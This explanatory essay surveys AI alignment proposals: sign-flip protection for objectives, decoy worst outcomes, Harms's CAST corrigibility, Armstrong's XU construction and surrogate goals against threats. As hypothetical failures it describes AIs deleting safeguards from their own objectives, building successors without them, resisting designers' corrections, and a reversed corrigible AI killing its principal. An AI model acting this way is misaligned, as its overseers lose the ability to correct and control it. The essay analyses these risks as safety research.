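A commenter on Yudkowsky's page pointed out that an AI with merged labels "won't care" if it has to choose between extinction and something worse. The same problem would arise with a severely ill person who begs to die. The commenter thought the AI would refuse to help because there is always some chance that the person will enjoy life again.

The example of the patient shows that the problem is worse than indifference. Suppose an AI can either let humanity go extinct or take a gamble with a 1% chance of preserving the present world and a 99% chance of torment. Under V, the gamble has an expected value of 0.1 − 990, or about −990, so extinction is far better. With merged labels, torment counts the same as extinction and the gamble is worth 0.1, so the AI takes it. It would accept any risk of torment for even a tiny chance of preserving the present world.

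No choice of numbers removes this drawback, because a sign flip reverses every comparison. If designers want the flipped AI to choose extinction over torment, the working AI has to prefer torment to extinction. The happiness-only objective has this property, since a working AI would choose a universe of torment with a few happy moments over an empty one. Merged labels are a compromise between this ordering and V's. An objective that ranks only these two outcomes at the bottom can't make the AI prefer extinction to torment both before and after a flip.

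How much this matters depends, as the commenter said, on how often such choices arise. Yudkowsky could reply that a Task AGI should not be making them. A vaccine designer does not decide when to end a patient's life, and the list includes operator-looping, the principle that people do any vital piece of thinking they can do themselves. The AI could know when to ask its operators without ranking two disasters. If every plan it can find is labeled "bad", it could stop and describe the plans to them. The judgment that torment is worse than death would then be left to people, so a software error could not reverse it.

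The reply works well for a hospital, where the doctors are available and have time to think. It works less well in a fast conflict with another AI, or when the operators are dead. The list limits operator-looping to steps that people can understand and that don't slow the AI so much that it becomes useless. A team that expects its first powerful AI to fight rivals on its own therefore has more reason than a team that wants a vaccine to want the bottom of V in the objective.

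Another commenter asked whether an AI could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, since value is mostly relative. To learn that somebody values being free of pain, an AI has to compare that state with being in pain. Merged labels partly answer this. An AI can learn that people prefer a cheeseburger to no cheeseburger, or a headache to a broken leg, without any comparison between two fates at or below the level of death. But if it learns that more pain is worse across the ordinary range, it could extend the pattern downwards and work out the rest for itself. The commenter asked whether the learner should avoid producing that information or avoid storing it, or whether this was still an open problem. Yudkowsky's page gives no method for either. (Whether a model trained on human text could lack the information at all is a further question.)

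### Deference as the only goal

The most developed current version of the approach leaves out human values altogether. In *0. CAST* (2024), Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed "corrigibility as singular target", or CAST. The AI's only goal would be to keep a chosen person or group, called the principal, able to understand, correct and control it. Harms argues that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all follow from this fairly simple idea. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms said that earlier proposals had treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as curing cancer, and that the other goal gave the AI a reason to resist the constraint.

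*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives examples of how strict this is. If the principal tells the AI to throw away all the food in the pantry and it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank, it has failed, because it was pursuing something other than the principal's control. An AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead has also failed. But an AI that finds the refrigerator door open may close it, because spoiled food is hard to restore and the door is easy to reopen, though it should tell the principal. It should also ask for advice before any irreversible or ambiguous decision, which is a version of operator-looping.

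This differs from learning what the principal wants and then providing it. Harms thinks that goals such as "want what the principal wants" are simpler than a full list of human values but probably lethal. An AI that wanted to share the principal's desires might save a record of the principal's brain and then kill everyone so that it could study the record undisturbed. An AI that wanted to satisfy the principal's desires might replace them with ones that were easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky rejects such goals for an early AGI because they contain enough information to identify V's minimum, while Harms rejects them even when the objective hasn't been negated.

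Harms also went through each item on Yudkowsky's list. Harms agreed with the entry on separation as stated, because a corrigible AI would be interested in the principal's utility function only incidentally, but called the agreement "more accidental than important". In Harms's view, the entry assumes that the AI explicitly calculates a utility whose sign a cosmic ray could flip, when an AI might have a sturdier structure. Harms disagreed more strongly with Yudkowsky's principle that an AI should not model minds, arguing that an AI cannot keep people in control without understanding what they are trying to do. An AI of this kind would therefore know a great deal about human preferences even though its objective did not mention them, so it would have less separation than a vaccine designer that knows only chemistry.

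The behavior of a reversed deferential AI depends on how its designers define deference. If deference means obeying instructions, the reversed AI disobeys them, which might be harmless when the order is to draw a cat but terrible when it is to keep patients out of pain. If deference means preserving the principal's ability to correct the AI, the reversed AI removes that ability. It could do this by killing or imprisoning the principal, but a prisoner could escape, so a thorough AI has some reason to prefer killing. Under either definition, the reversed AI does not have suffering as a goal in itself.

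A third definition does bring the worst outcomes back, and Harms used it in 2024 when trying to write the goal in mathematics. The formula measures a person's power by how much better things go, according to a set of values v, when the person acts on v than when the person acts on some other values v′:

power = E[v(outcome when the person acts on v)] − E[v(outcome when the person acts on v′)]

Here E is the average over many possible v and v′, drawn from a fixed distribution of values people might have. Harms intended the subtracted term as a baseline for having no power. An obedient AI might score 100 on the first term and 20 on the second, for a total of 80. But an AI can raise the total by making the second term as low as possible, and in 2025 Harms realised that it could do so without lowering the first.

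The trick depends on a difference between the two terms of the full formula. The person's actual values are v′ in both, but the person acts on v in the first and on v′ in the second. An AI that can detect whether people's actions match their values could obey people when there is a mismatch, and ruin the world by the standards of as many values as possible when there is none. If ruin scores −1000, the AI's total rises from 80 to 1100. Real people usually act on their actual values, so they would get the ruined world. Harms wrote that this could include torture, and that none of the researchers who read the original work seemed to have noticed the problem.

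This failure needs no sign flip because the formula already contains the minus sign. Harms called it very weak evidence that sign errors could cause astronomical suffering, and recommended extreme caution about putting a minus sign before anything that represents human values. The simplest repair deletes the second term, leaving an AI that maximises how well things go by the values people act on. Harms thought this version might gather power when instructions were ambiguous. It also has a problem with separation, since flipping the sign of the remaining term produces an AI that infers people's values from their actions and then minimises them. Harms advised discarding the formula but still favours the general idea.

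*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) takes the opposite approach. It reduces corrigibility to not resisting modification, and builds caution into the utility function by scoring outcomes higher when they resemble the starting state and are easier to reverse. An AI with the negated function would seek outcomes that are unlike the starting state and hard to reverse. Extinction probably fits better than torment, since rescuers could still free living prisoners. The original function would then rank torment above extinction, as the argument about comparisons predicts.

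An AI with no values of its own also wouldn't object to a cruel principal. Harms accepts that such agents would be amoral, and told Wiblin in their interview that the strategy is extremely dangerous and that halting the race for superintelligence would be wiser. Potham and Harms want certification for principals, audits, and technical limits that block some harmful actions no matter who orders them. But to block torture, the system would have to recognise it, which would put back part of the omitted description, though perhaps in a separate filter rather than in the objective. A team using separation by omission therefore has to weigh the risk of a reversed AI against the risk that its principals will misuse it.

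Researchers disagree about whether CAST would work even with a good principal. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubted that attempting it would make a superintelligence behave better on an early try. Harms wants to begin training with a narrow set of familiar tasks, teach the AI to be passive everywhere else, and relax that restriction "in a whitelist-style way" as testing proceeds. Potham and Harms propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to see whether models stay deferential as they get larger. Their tests cover shutdown, hidden resistance and conflicting orders, but not a reversed training signal. Essentially no empirical work on the proposal had followed by the time of the interview with Wiblin.

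## Keeping full human values and adding a decoy worst outcome

An AI with merged labels cannot tell that torment is worse than death. A decoy lets the designers keep that information in the objective. They give the AI all of V and add an invented event that it rates as worse than torment, so that a reversed AI pursues that event. The decoy moves what *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* calls the "distinguished minimum" of a true utility function.

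Yudkowsky described such a decoy in 2017, as a patch that looks obvious but fails. The objective is

U = V + W

where W is a large penalty for sheets of paper that carry a certain number. The number comes from SHA-256, a standard procedure that turns any text into a number of 256 binary digits. One applies it to the word "Nopenopenope" and adds 17. Nobody would write the result on paper by accident, so W is zero in ordinary life and the AI acts on V alone. The toy table gains a row:

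| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| The present world continues | +10 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Paperclip outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A universe of torment | −1000 | 0 | −1000 | +1000 |
| A universe of marked paper | 0 | −2000 | −2000 | +2000 |

If a cosmic ray reverses the whole of U, the AI fills the universe with marked paper. Everyone presumably dies, but this is no worse than the paperclip outcome. A working AI still ranks torment below extinction, so it turns down the gamble on torment that an AI with merged labels would accept.

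A sign flip still reverses every comparison, including those involving the decoy. The flipped AI prefers paper to torment only because the working AI prefers torment to paper, so the working AI would choose torment if forced to pick between the two. The designers are relying on that choice never coming up, which is more reasonable than relying on an AI never having to choose between torment and extinction.

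### How bad the decoy has to be

Suppose a flipped AI has R units of resources. Each unit it spends on torment lowers U by a, and each unit it spends on the decoy lowers U by b. If it spends x units on torment and the rest on paper, the total damage to U is

ax + b(R − x) = bR − (b − a)x

The flipped AI spends everything on paper when b is greater than a, because each unit then earns more points from paper than from torment. If b is smaller than a, it spends everything on torment, and the decoy achieves nothing. The table above uses R = 1000, a = 1 and b = 2. With b = 0.9, the flipped AI would get 900 points from paper and 1000 from torment, so it would choose torment.

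Penalizing a single yes-or-no event doesn't work, however heavy the penalty. Suppose W subtracts a million points if at least one marked sheet exists, and nothing more for further sheets. The flipped AI prints one sheet, which uses almost none of its 1000 units, and puts the rest into torment, their best remaining use. It ends with about 1,001,000 points and a universe of torment. Yudkowsky's description of W mentions a single piece of paper, but the flipped AI in his example tiles the universe with them, so W has to count sheets. Tobias Baumann reached a similar conclusion about decoys meant for threateners in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. His example is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and he suggests that it might be safer to let the penalty grow without limit as the sphere gets larger.

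The decoy can fail if later sheets of paper count for less than earlier ones. Suppose the first 100 units of resources used for paper do 2 points of damage each and the rest do 0.5. A flipped AI would use 100 units for paper and the remaining 900 for torment. Paper has to do more damage per unit than torment for every unit the AI controls, and for every kind of resource. Paper needs carbon, whereas simulated minds need mostly energy and computing hardware, so an AI that had run out of material for paper might turn to torment with its remaining resources. A participant in a forum discussion suggested using very specific computations as the decoy, which would compete with simulated minds for the same hardware.

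Making b enormous would distort a working AI's choices, because the AI also acts on W. Suppose it sees a one in 100,000 chance that somebody will someday fill the universe with marked paper. With b = 2, this lowers its expected value by 0.02 points, and it can mostly ignore the danger. With b = 1,000,000, the loss is 10,000 points, a hundred times what flourishing is worth, so the AI would give up flourishing for a modest reduction in the risk of paper. Forum commenters raised this worry, and one expected that someone would order a copy of the AI to carry out the forbidden act just to see what happened. Someone proposed in reply making the decoy only moderately worse per unit of resources than anything really bad.

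That requires the designers to know a. They would have to estimate how much disvalue a superintelligence could produce from a unit of matter or energy with technology that doesn't exist yet. If they estimate a at 1 and set b at 2, but a is actually 3, the flipped AI chooses torment. A wider safety margin allows for larger errors in the estimate but makes the working AI more preoccupied with paper.

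### Why the AI would delete the decoy

Yudkowsky's main objection is that an AI with the objective V + W would not keep it, although agents normally have good reason to keep their goals. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of a Gandhi who does not want people to be murdered. He refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he expects that taking it would lead to more murders. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser refuses to have its goal changed because it expects that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

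An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building a successor with the same objective. Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines a stronger property, which requires that the agent would build only successors that are similar in the relevant respect. For example, an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 50 is consistent, since it would approve of a successor with the same rule, but not stable, since it would also approve of one that maximised the score.

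According to Yudkowsky, V + W fails even the weaker test. The AI can work out that nobody would make the marked paper if W were not in its code, so it has a reason to build a successor without W.

To see how this happens with the toy numbers, suppose the AI is about to build a successor whose objective might have its sign flipped. The table scores what a flipped successor would do, both by the AI's objective and by V, which is all its designers care about. In the last row, W₂ is a new decoy that penalises blue tiles more heavily than anything else.

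| Successor's objective | What a flipped successor makes | Value to the AI (V + W) | Value to the designers (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V + W | Marked paper | −2000 | 0 |
| V | Torment | −1000 | −1000 |
| V + W₂ | Blue tiles | 0 | 0 |

The AI prefers to delete W, because it would rather have a flipped successor torment people than make paper. The decoy attracts a flipped AI only if U rates it below torment, and that same rating gives a working AI a reason to delete W. Once it does, the designers are back where they started, with an AI that pursues V and is one sign flip away from pursuing −V.

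The argument depends on the AI judging that a flip is possible. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of the Gandhi argument without that possibility. Its agents can rewrite their own policy or utility function at any step. If such an agent foresees the effects of a rewrite and judges the future by its current utility function, it makes only harmless changes. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a command that would permanently set its utility to the maximum. It doesn't use the command because its successor would win fewer games.

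The proof assumes that the environment does not respond to what is written inside the agent. A threatener who reads the AI's code violates that assumption. The model also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, which excludes changes caused by cosmic rays. The result doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's objection, because a decoy is useful only in situations the proof leaves out.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the general rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to a better outcome by its current function. They think this will usually happen because other agents can partly observe the function and treat the agent differently depending on what it is. An AI far more powerful than anyone around it would not have this reason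 to change. But an AI with a decoy worst outcome and unreliable memory would have a reason to change even if it were alone in the universe.

### An endless series of decoys

In the table, though, the AI does better by replacing W with a new decoy than by deleting it. Replacing W scores 0 because a flipped successor would then make blue tiles, which the AI minds no more than ordinary paperclips. The successor would in turn want to protect itself against blue tiles. Baumann notes that an agent with a decoy may have an incentive to apply the trick again. A participant in a forum discussion recalled that Caspar Oesterheld, who had first suggested the idea to Baumann, worried about an infinite series of decoys.

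By the designers' values, this series is better than deletion. A flipped successor with any adequate decoy would make something worthless instead of causing torment, so every version could be safe from the worst outcomes. However, the designers would no longer control what the decoys were. An AI that chose its next decoy by V + W would have no reason to avoid paper-like side effects that its designers considered harmless, but it would also have no reason to respect the practical limits they had put on W. If it kept the old decoys and added a worse one each time, the penalties would climb from 2000 to 3000 to 4000, and later versions would put more and more effort into preventing the decoys.

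The strength of these incentives depends on p, the probability of a flip. In the toy example, the AI gains 1000p points by deleting W and 2000p by replacing it. If p is one in a billion, both gains are tiny, and the effort of rewriting the objective could outweigh them. An AI could also improve its error correction, which would lower p and leave less to gain from changing the objective. But the designers gain 1000p from adding W, so they have little reason to add it when the AI has little reason to remove it. Raising the stakes doesn't help, because if torment scores minus one trillion and the decoy minus two trillion, the AI gains 1000 points from deleting W even when p is one in a billion.

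Setting b only slightly above a reduces the incentive to delete the decoy. With torment at −1000 and the decoy at −1010, the AI gains only 10p points by deleting it, while the designers still gain 1000p from having it. But the AI would gain 1010p by switching to a new decoy, so the small gap does not stop the series. The small gap also leaves almost no margin for error in estimating a.

### Giving the AI a reason to keep it

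Yudkowsky's fix for this problem with the patch is to choose a different kind of event for W, one that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the ordinary course of history. An example might be a hailstone of a certain rare shape. Such hailstones would form even if the AI deleted W from its successor, so the AI has a reason to want a successor that prevents them.

Suppose natural hailstones would lower U by 5 points, and a successor with W could prevent them all with effort worth 1 point. Keeping W then gains 4 points. Deleting it gains 1000p, as before, so the AI keeps W as long as p is below 0.4%. Yudkowsky adds that W's weight relative to V must be small enough that the AI spends only a little effort on easy prevention and doesn't neglect everything else. b can still exceed a, as required, as long as few hailstones form naturally and a flipped AI could make vastly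 more.

The patch gives the AI a reason not to delete W, but the AI can still add to it. A successor with V, W and a heavier decoy W₂ would prevent the hailstones, and would make blue tiles if its sign flipped. This successor scores better under V + W than one with only V and W, so the endless series remains possible. Yudkowsky did not pursue the patch and turned to leaving out the worst part of V, which he called a deeper solution.

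Baumann doesn't consider the problem insurmountable, partly because the agent could care intrinsically about keeping its modified utility function. In the toy example, a penalty of k points for any change would be enough if k exceeds 2000p, the most the AI can gain by rewriting the function. At a flip probability of one in a thousand, k would have to exceed 2 points. The penalty would also have to cover newly built successors, since the AI could otherwise leave its own code untouched and hand its resources to a machine without W.

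Such a penalty could discourage useful changes. Everitt and colleagues considered using the utility function to punish self-modification, but pointed out that some modifications are useful, such as those that make the agent compute faster. It may be hard to allow only those. Baumann similarly concedes in a footnote, crediting Johannes Treutlein, that there may be good but undiscovered reasons to change a utility function.

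An early team that adopts a decoy because it is unsure of its work would also make its mistakes harder to fix. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a misspecified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, even without a bonus for keeping the function. Baumann's penalty would add to that resistance.

Baumann's other reply is to use updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses a policy in advance, meaning a rule for how to respond to every possible input, and doesn't reconsider it at each step. If the best policy for V is to treat threats about platinum spheres as seriously as threats to people, the agent does that without adding W to its utility function, so it has no W to delete.

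This works for threats, but it gives up the protection against a sign flip because the agent's utility function is still plain V. If the sign flips and the agent recomputes its policy, it gets the best policy for −V, which is torment. Something similar is true of the language-model agents built to respond to decoy threats in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026). The paper's best method overall translates a decoy threat into an ordinary one before the model responds, so the agent acts as if it had the decoy goal, but that goal is not part of the model's own objective.

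Baumann's proposal for a "dormant" decoy has the same limitation. The agent would assign negative value to platinum spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat, which stops W from interfering with everyday decisions. But a flipped AI that nobody is threatening would gain nothing by making spheres and would minimize V instead, so a decoy has to be active all the time to protect against sign flips.

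### When only part of the objective flips

So far the error has reversed V and W together. If they are separate components, it could easily reverse just one:

| Outcome | −V + W | V − W |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | −100 | +100 |
| The present world continues | −10 | +10 |
| Paperclip outcome | 0 | 0 |
| A universe of torment | +1000 | −1000 |
| A universe of marked paper | −2000 | +2000 |

With −V + W, the AI creates a universe of torment. The decoy gives no protection, because the AI still avoids printing marked paper. With V − W, the AI fills the universe with marked paper and kills everyone. A plain V-maximiser could not fail in that way, so adding W creates a new extinction risk.

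A participant in a 2020 forum exchange described how the worse of these errors might arise. Suppose V comes from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an outcome, and the programmers add W in a separate line of code. A mistake in the sign of the reward model's output would then produce −V + W. The participant suggested training the reward model itself to rate some arbitrary thing below torture, so that the same mistake would flip both V and W. The network would have to learn that a universe full of the arbitrary thing is worse than a universe full of torture, but no human rater believes this and nobody has realistic examples of it.

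Even then, the error could be inside the model. If the error reversed only the part that represents suffering, the AI would seek suffering and still avoid the decoy. The participant also considered using two decoys, so that damage to one would leave the other in place. This helps if one error removes a decoy and a second then reverses everything else, but not if an error reverses only V, giving −V + W₁ + W₂, because the AI then avoids both decoys.

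V + W also fails Yudkowsky's test of removing a component and then flipping the rest, because removing W and flipping what remains gives −V. At best, a decoy raises the number of errors needed from one to two, and if V has its own sign, one error is still enough.

### Is any objective good in both directions?

Baumann quotes a more ambitious question from Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles asked whether there is a utility function that leads to good outcomes when an agent maximises it but not to bad outcomes when an agent minimises it. Baumann offers decoys as a possible answer, but they meet this condition only if "bad" means worse than extinction, because a universe of marked paper has no people in it.

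Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave two more ambitious answers. In the one that Baumann quotes, B₁ and B₂ are two different excellent outcomes. The utility function gives B₁ a score of +1, B₂ a score of −1, and everything else 0. A maximiser brings about B₁, while a minimiser brings about B₂, which is just as good for people.

Armstrong attached a condition about which probabilistic combinations of outcomes the agent can create, and a calculation shows why it matters. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both worth +100 under V, and the agent has two plans:

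| Plan | Score under Armstrong's function | Expected value under V |
|---|---|---|
| 50% B₁, 50% torment | 0.5 | −450 |
| 60% B₁, 40% B₂ | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | +100 |

The agent chooses the plan with a 50% chance of torment, although the other plan guarantees an excellent outcome. This wouldn't happen if it could produce B₁ for certain, because no other plan would score as high. But a real AI is rarely certain, and this function scores torment, extinction and the present world all at 0, so the AI has no reason to care which of them results if it fails.

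The function tolerates some errors besides a complete reversal. If a programmer forgets the minus sign on B₂, both excellent outcomes score +1 and the AI aims for either. If the whole function were later flipped, the AI would avoid both and treat everything else as equal. That is much worse, but it takes two mistakes. The construction does not protect against an error in the description of B₁.

Armstrong's other answer, which he considered more useful, keeps the full ranking of outcomes. Let U be a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and let X be some trivial feature of the world, such as the position of a switch, that the agent can easily set to +1 or −1. The agent's objective is the product XU. To get a suitable U from the toy table, add 1000 to each value of V and divide by 1100:

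| Outcome | U | XU when X = +1 | XU when X = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| The present world continues | 0.92 | +0.92 | −0.92 |
| Paperclip outcome | 0.91 | +0.91 | −0.91 |
| A universe of torment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The highest number in the last two columns is +1, for flourishing with the switch at +1. The lowest is −1, for flourishing with the switch at −1. A maximiser and a minimiser therefore both produce flourishing and differ only in where they leave the switch. Torment scores in the middle of the scale, so neither has a reason to produce it.

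This also handles uncertainty better than B₁ and B₂. A maximiser that sets X to +1 and a minimiser that sets X to −1 both choose the plan with the highest expected U. They would choose extinction over torment, and would not accept a large risk of torment for a slightly better chance of flourishing.

The construction works because an agent that controls X can turn any score positive or negative. In effect, it looks for the outcome where U is furthest from zero. This makes it easy to see which errors are safe:

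- If an error replaces U with −U, flourishing is still furthest from zero, at −1, and the agent still aims for it.
- If an error replaces U with 1 − U, flourishing scores 0 and torment scores 1. A maximiser and a minimiser now both aim for torment.
- If an error subtracts 1 from every value of U, flourishing scores 0 and torment scores −1, with the same result.

The reversal to 1 − U could realistically happen if one group of programmers treats 1 as the best rating and another treats it as the worst. Subtracting a constant is an even more surprising source of danger, because it makes no difference to an ordinary utility function. XU tolerates a subtraction of less than half the range but fails beyond that, so it replaces a vulnerability to minus signs with a vulnerability to shifts. The same requirement rules out using V directly, since torment at −1000 is ten times as far from zero as flourishing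 at +100.

The agent also has to be able to change X after the error. If the switch jams at +1 and the sign then flips, the agent minimises U and torments everyone. If it jams at −1, even a working maximiser of XU tries to make U as low as possible. Suppose the switch ends up at −1 with probability q, whatever the agent does, and at +1 otherwise. The expected score is then (1 − q)E[U] − qE[U] = (1 − 2q)E[U], where E[U] is the expected value of U. A maximiser therefore tries to raise U when q is below one half and to lower it when q is above one half. Anyone who takes control of the switch controls the sign of the AI's objective.

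Yudkowsky's objection about reflective consistency also applies to XU. If a working AI gives its successor XU and the successor is flipped, the successor will bring about flourishing with the switch at −1, which the working AI scores at −1. If it drops X and gives its successor plain U, a flipped successor will bring about torment, which the working AI scores at 0. The working AI prefers torment to flourishing with the switch at −1, so at a flip probability of one in a thousand it gains a thousandth of a point on average by removing the safeguard. B₁ and B₂ have the same problem, because the working AI scores the excellent outcome B₂ below everything else and would prefer a successor that brought about almost any other outcome.

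## Decoys as a defence against threats

A decoy that fails against a sign flip might still help against extortion if it persuades a threatener to target marked paper instead of people.

A threatener with no opinion about human welfare can still discover that torment is the most effective threat, by reading the AI's objective or by running a copy of the AI and trying threats until one works. V doesn't have to be written down. If an AI infers human preferences from evidence, Baumann expects threats to involve the most effective violations of those preferences. Leaving V out removes this weakness from the AI but not from its operators, who still care about torment and can give the AI orders.

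The disaster happens if the AI refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The threatener may have committed to doing so in advance to make the threat credible. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a similar problem in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If neither can check the other's commitment before making its own, their demands may add up to 120%. Promising to back down when demands clash may not help, because the other side could exploit the promise by demanding more.

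The earlier extortion example, in which an AI that expects +100 must give up 10 points or risk torment at −1000, shows how much of the harm comes from failed threats. Suppose the AI gives in 90% of the time, and the threatener carries out half of the threats that the AI refuses. The expected loss under V is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1100 = 9 + 55 = 64

If the threatener had instead threatened to print marked paper, with everything else the same, the loss would be 9. The decoy removes the loss of 55 that comes from the one case in twenty where the threatener carries out its threat. The 9 remains because the AI still gives in as often as before.

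### Surrogate goals

A decoy adopted for this purpose is called a surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the centre, which studies worst-case risks from AI. Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

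Unlike a decoy against sign flips, a surrogate goal doesn't have to be worse than torment. A threatener compares the resources each threat would take to carry out and how likely the target is to give in. The target therefore only has to respond to a threat against its surrogate goal as strongly as it would to an ordinary threat that takes the same resources, or very slightly more strongly to break the tie.

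In Baumann's platinum-sphere example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her. She gives herself a strong aversion to one exact kind of platinum sphere, hoping that Bob will threaten to make one instead. For this to work, the aversion must not interfere with the rest of her life. Such spheres hardly ever occur naturally, and she could make them rarer still by specifying a temperature or an irregular shape. In the dormant version, she minds spheres only when somebody makes them as a threat, so she must also be able to tell threats from trade. A manufacturer who already sells spheres and offers to stop for a fee is proposing a trade, whereas someone who starts making them because Alice hates them is extorting her. Baumann thinks this difference is quite hard to detect reliably.

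Bob must also have no reason to combine the decoy with the original threat. If Alice had chosen "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, a death threat would violate both goals at once. Spheres avoid that overlap, but if Bob needed the largest possible threat, he might still threaten to make a sphere and kill her too, even if she cares more about spheres than about death. It helps if bigger spheres are worse, because Bob can then strengthen his threat by threatening to make a bigger one.

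Bob will threaten Alice's life if he believes she is only pretending to hate spheres. If he is wrong and she really hates them, she is no worse off than before. Once she has changed, though, she has a reason to hide it, because revealing her aversion invites threats. Baumann suggests announcing the change beforehand. AI systems may have an easier time, because a threatener could run a faithful simulation of the AI to check its goals, and designers could include the surrogate goal from the start.

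Baumann's last condition is that the decoy should neither help nor harm threateners. Alice's decoy might make extorting her more attractive, because making a sphere is legal and murder isn't. A decoy that made extortion harder would also be a problem, because threateners would have a reason to punish people for adopting one, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal. The balance could also shift over time. Better mining technology would make spheres cheaper, and a platinum shortage would make them more expensive. Baumann therefore suggests a rule that picks a different decoy for each set of circumstances, so that threatening the decoy is always about as easy as threatening the original goal.

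The problem becomes harder with more people. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, one death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts a different decoy, a threat involving the sphere puts pressure only on Alice, and Bob may go back to the death threat. The family would need decoys that overlap as much as their original goals do. Baumann doesn't know how many agents could coordinate on that, particularly when some might do better by choosing a different decoy.

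Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds two obstacles, one of which is private information. Suppose Alice believes that hiring an assassin costs $50,000, so she takes a $50,000 sphere as seriously as a death threat. If Bob knows an assassin who charges $45,000, he will still threaten to kill her. She could deflect this threat by taking a $40,000 sphere just as seriously, but that makes extortion cheaper for everyone else. DiGiovanni expresses the discount as a ratio α, the cost of the original threat divided by the cost of the decoy threat that gets the same response. Here α is $50,000/$40,000, or 1.25. A higher α deflects more threats but weakens Alice's bargaining position.

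The other obstacle is that people judge what an agent cares about by watching what it does. Alice shows she cares about her safety by looking both ways before crossing the road, but a well-designed decoy never affects her behaviour, so nobody sees evidence that she minds spheres. She could prove it by spending some money on preventing them, but that would waste resources. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

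### When both sides know about the decoy

A critic on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, formalised a more fundamental objection, that an agent has a reason to bargain harder if it knows a decoy will make conflict less damaging.

In the critic's example, a merchant's caravan meets bandits. If the bandits are armed and the caravan resists, both sides get hurt and the goods are destroyed. The decoy is an agreement to treat an unarmed demand exactly like an armed one. Each cell gives the caravan's payoff first and the bandits' second.

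| | Armed demand | Unarmed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan would have given in to armed bandits and now gives in to unarmed ones, both sides gain a point because no goods get trampled. But a merchant who knows that the bandits have left their weapons at home can order the caravan to resist, and get 9 instead of 4. The bandits then get −1 instead of the 3 they would have got without the decoy. If they expect this, they may bring their weapons after all. A caravan with orders to resist then ends up in the real fight that the decoy was supposed to prevent.

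The temptation remains even if a share ε of the bandits don't cooperate and are still armed. Resisting is worth 9(1 − ε) − 2ε on average, and giving in is worth 4(1 − ε) + 3ε, so resisting is better whenever fewer than half are armed. In a population of many merchants and bandit groups, the merchants who order resistance would do best and others would copy them. The bandits might eventually give up and become farmers, which seems fine. But the same pressure could stop a useful bridge from being built if an investor who wanted to charge for it were in the bandits' position.

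In the comments, another researcher replied that the caravan should make a stronger commitment than treating the two kinds of demand alike. It should work out what it would do if every demand were armed, and then do that. Bandits should leave their weapons at home only for caravans that have made this commitment. The critic agreed that this would solve the problem but had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment, because a world without unarmed demands might be too different for anyone to say what the caravan would have done there. The commitment seemed more realistic for very advanced AIs.

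A defender of surrogate goals proposed a more practical arrangement, in which two parties send lawyers to negotiate and pay them as though the decoy losses were real. The lawyers may know the losses are fake, but their pay gives them a reason to avoid those losses. The clients could still cheat by hiring more aggressive lawyers than usual. The arrangement is most convincing for a single negotiation, or for an AI that takes over all of its principal's decisions at once, and less convincing for a company that spends years training its AIs while knowing they will have decoys.

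The critic also raised some smaller objections:

- An agent might waste resources protecting its decoy, for example by campaigning to ban water guns because it treats them like real ones. It could avoid this by applying the rule only to agents that have accepted the arrangement.
- An agent might refuse a decoy in order to look tough and get better terms later. The critic thought this quite likely in repeated dealings and did not expect a simple solution.
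- People don't seem to use decoys, which is odd if they work. The critic suggested that they may do so without noticing, as when a quarrel stops at shouting or a fist fight stops short of murder. People are also worse than AIs might be at making commitments that others can trust.
- Companies could use similar agreements to avoid price wars at their customers' expense. The critic accepted this but regarded it as a risk of any research that helps AIs cooperate.

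### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals in 2022. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A *safe* Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In DiGiovanni's notation, p is the list of everyone's original strategies and f(p) is the list after the change. The change f is safe if, for every p under consideration and every party i,

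payoff to i under f(p) ≥ payoff to i under p

A surrogate goal approximately meets the condition that nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go or agree on what a fair deal would be. The target gives in as often as before and failed threats do less harm, but the small discount that attracts threateners to the decoy may let them demand slightly more.

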